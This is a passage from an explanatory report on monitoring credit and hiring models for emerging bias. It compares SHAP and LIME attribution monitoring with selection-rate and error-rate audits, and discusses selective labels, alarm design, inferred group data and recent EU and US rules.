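Different attribution methods often disagree about the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a loan-default model built from 32,581 credit applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43, where 1 means identical order, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5.

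Disagreement between methods doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and treat absent features in the same way. Otherwise the methods measure different things.

The lending model shows what this means for a monitor. In the configuration Patel used, LIME reports how steeply the score changes with each feature. For postcode risk, that slope is −0.4 for every applicant. When group B's mean postcode risk rises to 1, its average Shapley value falls from 0 to −0.40, but the LIME value stays the same. A monitor built on these slopes would miss the change. (By default, LIME instead divides each continuous feature into four ranges, so its values depend on which range the applicant is in.)

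A lender should therefore choose an attribution method based on what the method measures, and keep using it. If the lender has to switch, it can recompute the reference window with the new method so that the switch doesn't trigger an alarm.

### Are explanations worse for some groups?

If attributions were less accurate for one group, a monitor could misjudge that group in particular. Popoola and Sheppard conclude in their survey that explanations are often worse for minorities, because a method has less data to learn how the model behaves around them. They credit Begley and colleagues with finding this among patients, but the experiments by Begley and colleagues use census and criminal justice data, so other studies cited in the survey are better evidence.

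*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often an explanation's simplified model gives the same prediction as the real one. It tested four explanation methods on two types of model, using data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. With LIME, agreement for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average. The 21.4-point gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students, grouped by race, would pass the bar exam, while the gap for a simpler model of the same data was 2.0 points. The worst-served group wasn't always the minority.

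SHAP had no such gaps when it used all the features, which follows from the efficiency property of Shapley values. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to a few features.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that is useful for monitoring. Let $\bar e_A$ and $\bar e_B$ be the average amounts by which the explanations overstate the scores in each group. Then

$$\text{gap in explained scores}-\text{gap in actual scores}=\bar e_A-\bar e_B$$

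Errors of the same average size in both groups don't distort the gap between them. A lender can check whether the average errors match by adding up the attributions and comparing the totals with the actual scores in each group. However, this check can't show whether the method has divided the total correctly among the features.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared the quality of explanations for two groups across 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and quality measure. The measures included whether an explanation identifies the features that matter and how much it varies between runs. The difference between groups was significant at the 5 percent level in 30 combinations (18.5 percent), compared with about eight expected by chance. It was significant in 29.6 percent of the tests for SHAP and 11.1 percent of those for LIME.

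The overall pattern is hard to explain by chance, but the individual results are weak. Each test compared only five averages per group, so the smallest p-value it could normally produce was 0.008, while a Bonferroni correction for 162 tests would require 0.0003. Eleven of the 30 differences were in the number of features with sizeable attributions, and these differences may correctly reflect how the model works. Variation between runs differed significantly between groups in only one of 36 tests.

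A group's small size doesn't seem to be the main cause of gaps in agreement. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used LIME on simulated data and varied possible causes one at a time. Unequal numbers of training examples produced gaps of at most 1.6 percentage points. Missing part of one group's range of values produced gaps of up to 4.5 points. Giving each group a different relationship between inputs and outcome produced gaps of up to 27.6 points. The largest gaps were all for neural networks.

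These studies compare groups at one moment, while monitoring tracks changes over time. An error that stays the same cancels out when a lender compares this month's attributions with those at release. The simulations suggest that the error might change if one group's circumstances change and the lender then retrains the model. A lender that uses LIME should therefore recheck LIME's accuracy in each group after every retraining.

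Errors are not always accidental, because a model's owner can deliberately make its attributions look innocent.

### Text, images and time series

The monitoring methods described so far rely on columns with fixed meanings. Postcode risk means the same thing for every applicant, so its average attribution is meaningful. Text and images don't have such columns. The fortieth word might be "manager" in one job application and "netball" in another, so an average attribution for the fortieth word would be meaningless. So would an average for a pixel that shows skin in one photograph and a wall in another.

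An employer could instead average the attributions of each word wherever it appears. But a word that reveals an applicant's sex might occur in only 1 percent of women's applications. If 200 women apply each week, the weekly average for that word would rest on about two examples, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 its margin of error would be about 0.7. Testing many inputs at once is also a bigger problem. A small image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, so testing each pixel at the 5 percent level would produce about 2,500 false alarms every time.

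A monitor could sort words or parts of an image into named categories, such as job titles and hobbies in text, or skin and background in photographs, and track the total attribution of each category. The sorting requires another model, whose mistakes may differ between groups. The lender or employer also has to decide what it means for a word or part of an image to be absent. Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the monitored model's response to it may be arbitrary.

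Another option is to use a network's internal dimensions as the features, as Özbulak and colleagues did for medical images. A monitoring team can then measure differences between groups, but wouldn't know what to inspect after an alarm about dimension 212. The study compares patient groups but doesn't follow them over time. Mougan Navarro lists non-tabular data as one limitation of the monitoring methods in the thesis.

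Time series are an intermediate case because their measurements have names but each is recorded at many moments. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) combines related measurements and neighbouring moments into blocks and computes one attribution per block. The paper tested this method by explaining one example from each of four datasets with ten different background samples. Its results stayed similar across samples, while KernelSHAP's varied the most.

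## Comparison with audits of decisions and outcomes

A lender can also look for bias without attributions, by comparing what happens to people in each group. A selection-rate audit compares decisions or scores, such as the shares of women and men whose loans the lender approves. An error-rate audit compares mistakes, such as the shares of creditworthy women and men whom the lender refuses. Both audits require each applicant's group, and the error-rate audit also requires true outcomes.

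| | Attribution monitoring | Selection-rate audit | Error-rate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data besides group membership | Model, applications, background sample | Decisions or scores | Decisions and true outcomes |
| Delay | Until enough people apply | Until enough people apply | Until their outcomes are known |
| Criteria it can check | Equal treatment, gaps in average scores | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity, equalized odds, calibration |
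| Concept drift with a fixed model | Invisible | Invisible | Visible, if the outcomes include refused applicants |
| Faults after scoring, such as a wrong cut-off | Invisible | Visible in decisions | Visible |
| Help in finding a cause | Points to an input | Points to a group, branch or stage | Points to a group and a type of error |

A selection-rate audit is the easiest of the three to run because a regulator can do it from a list of decisions, without access to the model. However, the result depends on how the auditor summarises the rates. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a model of LendingClub loans that flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. A correction that set a separate cut-off for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but raised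 the share of borrowers flagged from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every group. An audit should therefore report the rates as well as their ratio.

### Weaknesses of error-rate audits

Error-rate audits can check the criteria that attributions can't, but the outcomes they rely on arrive late. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) monitors error rates in the COMPAS data, where the outcome is whether a defendant reoffends within two years. An audit in December 2026 of a tool that predicts this outcome can only cover people scored before December 2024. A lender can use missed payments in the first few months as an early substitute for default, but this could mislead if one group tends to fall behind later than another.

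The outcomes are also incomplete, because a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that lenders often build credit models on accepted applicants for the same reason, so the model and the audit can have the same gap in their data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that an audit of only approved applicants can miss unfair lending. Among people the lender approved, the approval rate is 100 percent in every group, so the measured gap in equal opportunity is always zero, however unfair the lender is.

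A common remedy is to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved and include those predictions in the audit. In world 2 of the earlier example, the lender refuses 50 of 100 applicants from group B, including 24 of the 60 who would repay, so the true-positive rate is 60 percent. If the lender predicts from old data that only 10 of the refused applicants would have repaid, it calculates a rate of 36 out of 46, or 78 percent. The rate in group A is 80 percent, so the audit would show a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 20.

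Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for this distortion. Let $r$ be the share of the group that the lender refuses, $\epsilon$ the amount by which the prediction overstates the repayment rate of those refused, and $q$ the group's overall repayment rate once the predictions are included. Then

$$\text{estimated TPR}=\text{TPR}\times\left(1-\frac{r\,\epsilon}{q}\right)$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28 and $q$ is 0.46. These values turn 60 percent into 78 percent. If two groups have the same prediction error and $q$, the distortion is greater in the group that the lender refuses more often.

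Valdrighi and colleagues estimate $\epsilon$ by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This works only if the lender sometimes approves such people. If the lender applies a strict cut-off that never changes, there are no approved applicants below it to learn from. Their algorithm therefore encourages some exploratory approvals, and in partly simulated environments it was about as fair as a decision-maker that knew every outcome.

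Without such approvals, an auditor can still calculate the range of possible true-positive rates. The rate is 100 percent if none of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid, and 42 percent (36 of 86) if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the general problem of what such incomplete records can establish about a model's accuracy and fairness.

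Even complete labels can be wrong. Suppose an employer wants to hire people who would do the job well, and 60 of 100 applicants in each group would. Supervisors recognise all 60 in group A but only 45 in group B. A model that reproduces their ratings selects 60 people from group A and 45 from group B. The true-positive rate measured against those ratings is 100 percent in both groups, so the model passes the audit, but the rate measured against actual ability is 75 percent in group B.

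Narla cites a hiring study by Sariola and co-authors that points to a similar problem. After they resampled the data so that groups had equal rates of the outcome, the usual measures suggested parity. Data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers comparable applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10 percent. Attribution monitoring doesn't solve this either, because a model trained on biased labels can have stable attributions.

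### A test of attributions against error rates

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is by Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. Without retraining the model, they added random noise to the age and race features of the test data and compared false-positive rates for a protected and a privileged group. A false positive here is a person the model flagged as likely to reoffend but who did not reoffend.

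| Drift | Protected group | Other group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.84% | 10.17% | 27.7 | 3.7 |
| Weak | 44.50% | 13.23% | 31.3 | 3.4 |
| Strong | 70.39% | 36.17% | 34.2 | 1.9 |

Under strong drift, the false-positive rate nearly doubled in the protected group, while accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points in each group. Age was not among the five features with the largest average SHAP attributions before or after the drift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP rankings would have approved a model that had become discriminatory.

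The experiment shows that a list of top features can miss serious harm, but not that the attributions stayed the same. It tested a fixed model on the same people with noisier data, so the extra false positives must have come from changed predictions. By efficiency, the attributions for those predictions must have changed too. Ranking the features discarded this information, much as Amazon's ranking alarm does. The study didn't compare attributions by group, which a bias monitor would do.

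Whether the drift was especially bad for the protected group depends on the measure. The gap between the two groups' rates grew by 6.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the protected group's rate to the other group's fell from 3.7 to 1.9 because the other group's rate more than tripled.

A selection-rate audit might have missed the wider gap as well. The published figures don't include the share of each group that the model flagged, but one can estimate it from the accuracy and the false-positive rate. If the groups were Black and white defendants with the reoffending rates in Chouldechova's data, 51 and 39 percent, the flagged share rose from about 52 to 80 percent in the protected group and from about 19 to 47 percent in the other. The gap stayed at about 33 points, so an alarm on the gap would not have gone off, although an alarm on each group's own rate would have.

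The drift was also artificial. Random noise in people's recorded age or race is a poor imitation of a recession or a new group of applicants. The researchers did test one natural change by training models on US household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's top five features stayed in the same order, while the order changed for another tree-based model. This test didn't compare groups.

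As a remedy, Zafar and colleagues propose a monitor that combines SHAP rankings with a simplified copy of the model, a test for changes in the inputs and an estimate of the model's performance. It raises an alert if any of these signals does. It did so in all 22 conditions of the main experiment, including one in which noise reduced a measure of the model's performance only from 87.00 to 86.99 percent. All 22 conditions involved drift, so the experiment did not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, which the researchers acknowledge they still need to test. The monitor also doesn't track false-positive rates by group, because it is meant for use before outcomes are known.

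### Monitors of selection and error rates

A monitor repeats an audit regularly, so it has to distinguish real changes from chance variation. Amazon's method, described in AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, calculates a confidence interval for the gap in each period and sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside an allowed range, such as −10 to +10 points. In the earlier lending example, group B's approval rate fell to 29 percent while group A's stayed at 50. With 200 applicants from group B and 1,800 from group A, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 28 points, so the monitor sends an alert. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval runs from about 0 to 43 points, so it doesn't.

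Adding up small excesses over several periods can help with this. Narla uses a cumulative-sum alarm, known as CUSUM. If $d_t$ is the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups in period $t$, the running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-0.11)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 to $S_t$ each period and triggers the alarm in the third. A gap of 0.12 takes eleven periods, and one of 0.11 or less never triggers it. A lender whose gap was zero at release could therefore drift to a gap of 0.10 without an alarm. The lender could catch this by tracking the change in the gap since release instead.

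Narla tested the alarm on 21 combinations of model and dataset, in eight evaluations that drew on seven independent data sources. The models had all received a correction for unequal selection rates. In a simulation, the gap then moved 60 percent of the way back to its original size. The results fall into three groups:

- Nine models set off the alarm within two periods of release because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1.
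- Five set it off seven or eight periods after the simulated drift began. All five used the same law school data.
- Seven never set it off, in some cases because their gap had been small to begin with.

These results show how the alarm behaves on a smooth, invented change, but not how early it would detect bias in a real system. They also show that small groups can inflate the gap in error rates. One COMPAS model had a gap of 1.00, the largest possible, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without these two groups, the gap was 0.30.

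Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, provide monitors with mathematically guaranteed error bounds. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of the gap and a margin of error. When it can observe everything relevant about the process, the simplest version of the margin is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{(b-a)^2}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible values of the measure, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. For a gap in approval rates, $a$ is −1, $b$ is 1, and $n$ is the number of pairs with one applicant from each group. A margin of 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence requires about 740 applicants from each group, or 37 weeks if 20 members of the smaller group apply each week.

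In simulated lending, the monitor's estimates of approval gaps and equal opportunity centred on the true values, and each update took tens of microseconds. But only approved applicants could repay or default in the simulation, so the problem of selective labels remains. A more general version, for processes the monitor can only partly observe, was far less practical. After about 700 million observations of simulated lending, its interval still covered every possible value.

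The guarantees of Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the process doesn't change, which limits their use for emerging bias. Suppose a lender has no approval gap for two years and then a gap of 21 points for six months. The average gap since release is about 4 points. The lender can use only recent periods or restart the monitor regularly, but both options leave less data for each estimate.

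No monitor can handle every kind of change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that without assumptions about how a process changes, nobody can predict its long-run average, because the process might behave the same way for any length of time and then reverse. They also distinguish between a guarantee that holds at each moment and one that holds at all moments simultaneously. A lender that checks its monitor every week needs the second kind, for the same reason it needs sequential tests.

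Baumeister and colleagues also applied a monitor to real decisions, using records that online platforms have to submit under the EU's Digital Services Act. They tracked how often Google Play moderated content automatically in December 2025. The share was consistently above 90 percent for Italian and English content but often fell below 80 percent for German, except at weekends, when it approached 100 percent. They suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators, but this is a guess, because the rates don't show the cause.

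An audit of a model's selection rates may no longer apply after the model is updated. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) gives a method for identifying which updated models would have the same gap in selection rates as the current one. In its experiments, the estimated gaps for these models were within 0.005 of the true gaps.

### What attributions add when a lender already tracks selection rates

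Monitoring attributions may reveal a change sooner than auditing decisions. An approval rate treats an applicant who just misses the cut-off the same as one who misses it by a wide margin, while scores and attributions preserve the difference. Suppose that, in the earlier lending model, group B's average income attribution falls by 0.05, which lowers its approval rate from 50 to about 47 percent. The table gives the number of group B applicants needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent level, assuming that the lender knows the exact values at release.

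| What the lender tests | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| Income attribution only | 785 |
| Income attribution, with a correction for testing 20 features | 1,490 |
| Average score | 1,570 |
| Approval rate | 2,470 |

Testing attributions requires far fewer applicants than testing approval rates, but most of this advantage disappears if the lender tracks average scores, which don't require attributions. A lender rarely knows in advance which feature will shift, so the second row is more realistic than the first. Attributions would do better if the shift were in a feature that contributes little to the variation in scores, and worse if it were spread over many features.

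Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In Mougan Navarro's experiment, comparing predictions tracked the arrival of a previously absent group about as well as the attribution-based detector did. In the FairCanary case study, comparing predictions also triggered the alert, and the attributions served only to trace the cause.

Attributions are therefore most clearly useful for diagnosis. They can also reveal changes whose effects cancel out, before a later change stops them from cancelling. None of these studies ran both kinds of monitor on a real deployed model and measured which gave the earlier warning, so the case for using attributions as an early warning still rests mainly on calculations and simulations.

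### When group data are missing

Many lenders don't have the group data that all these comparisons require. The best remedy is to ask applicants. A representative sample is enough to estimate the gaps, but people who answer voluntarily may differ from those who don't.

When race or ethnicity isn't recorded, analysts often estimate it from names and addresses. A widely used US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood with that of people who share their surname. Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and members of group B are four times as likely as others to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are then (0.4/0.6) × 4, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

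Using addresses this way is risky when postcode is also an input to the model. In the earlier example of a divided city, where postcode adds 6 points in the north and subtracts 6 in the south, the true gap in average scores is 7.2 points. A lender that assumes all northerners belong to group *a* and all southerners to group *b* will calculate a gap of 12 points.

The problem gets worse over time. If people moved until both groups were evenly spread across the city, the true gap would fall to zero, but the lender would still calculate 12. A lender that infers group membership from postcode alone can't detect changes in how postcode relates to group, and such changes are one of the main ways bias can emerge. Including surnames reduces the problem, and the lender could detect it by regularly checking its estimates against a sample of people whose group is known.

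A lender without group data can still run the explanation shift detector on all applicants, but the result won't show whether one group has lost out.

### What the law calls for

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use an automated tool for employment decisions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 percent of the most selected category and 45 percent of another, the second category's impact ratio is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use true outcomes or feature attributions.

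An annual audit can also miss bias that develops soon afterward. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective".

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. The article doesn't prescribe a fairness measure, so selection rates, error rates and attributions could all be part of the evidence.

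The requirements that providers must monitor for compliance don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring models, and August 2, 2028 for systems that form part of other products.

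The same amendment makes it easier to obtain group data. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, a category that excludes sex and age. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that these newly included organisations may use the data only when strictly necessary to prevent risks to health or safety, violations of fundamental rights or unlawful discrimination. A bank that buys a scoring model can therefore have a legal basis for checking the model's effects on ethnic groups. According to the amendment's preamble, the permission should already be available while providers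 prepare for the later deadlines.

US federal credit law has moved in the other direction. The rule that ended the effects test in July 2026 also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm from a neutral practice (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Under this approach, a gap in approval rates is weak evidence of a violation. Attributions could show that a model uses a protected feature or relies heavily on a proxy, but not why the lender chose it.

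Federal statutes such as the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act still allow disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* adds that states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules. Disparate-impact cases usually start with selection rates, and attributions can help identify which part of a model produces a gap in those rates. However, federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases. An executive order of April 2025 directs them to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* from NCLC, a consumer law centre.

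### A combined procedure

Since audits measure what happens to people and attributions help to explain it, a lender can use attributions for early warning and diagnosis and leave the verdict to audits:

1. Before release, choose the fairness criteria and decide how large a change in each would require action. Store a fixed background sample and a set of applications, along with each group's attributions, average scores, approval rates and, where available, error rates. Arrange to obtain group data for at least a sample of future applicants.
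2. Every week, compare each group's attributions, average scores and approval rates with those at release, using tests that allow for repeated checking. Treat an alarm from any of these as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bias.
3. After an alarm, use the attributions to find the inputs responsible. Check whether someone changed how the data are recorded, whether the applicants changed, and whether the model changed. Running the old and new models on the stored applications helps to answer the last question.
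4. Measure the effect on decisions with a selection-rate audit. This can settle whether the lender still meets demographic parity without waiting for repayments. If the cause is a fault in the data, repair it immediately.
5. If the applicants really have changed, test whether the scores are still accurate for each group. Approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, within limits on the size of the loans, and record who repays. Include these loans in an error-rate audit, weighting them to represent everyone the lender refused.
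6. Repeat the random approvals and the error-rate audit on a fixed schedule, even when no alarm has gone off, because concept drift may leave attributions and approval rates unchanged. In the earlier rail line example, about a third of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid. If the lender approved 20 of them at random, about 7 would repay, although the original score implied that none would.
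7. After correcting or retraining the model, repeat the audits before release, since an update can close one gap and open another, as Davis and colleagues found. Then recompute the stored attributions with the new model, but keep the original approval and error rates so that a series of small changes can't hide a large one.
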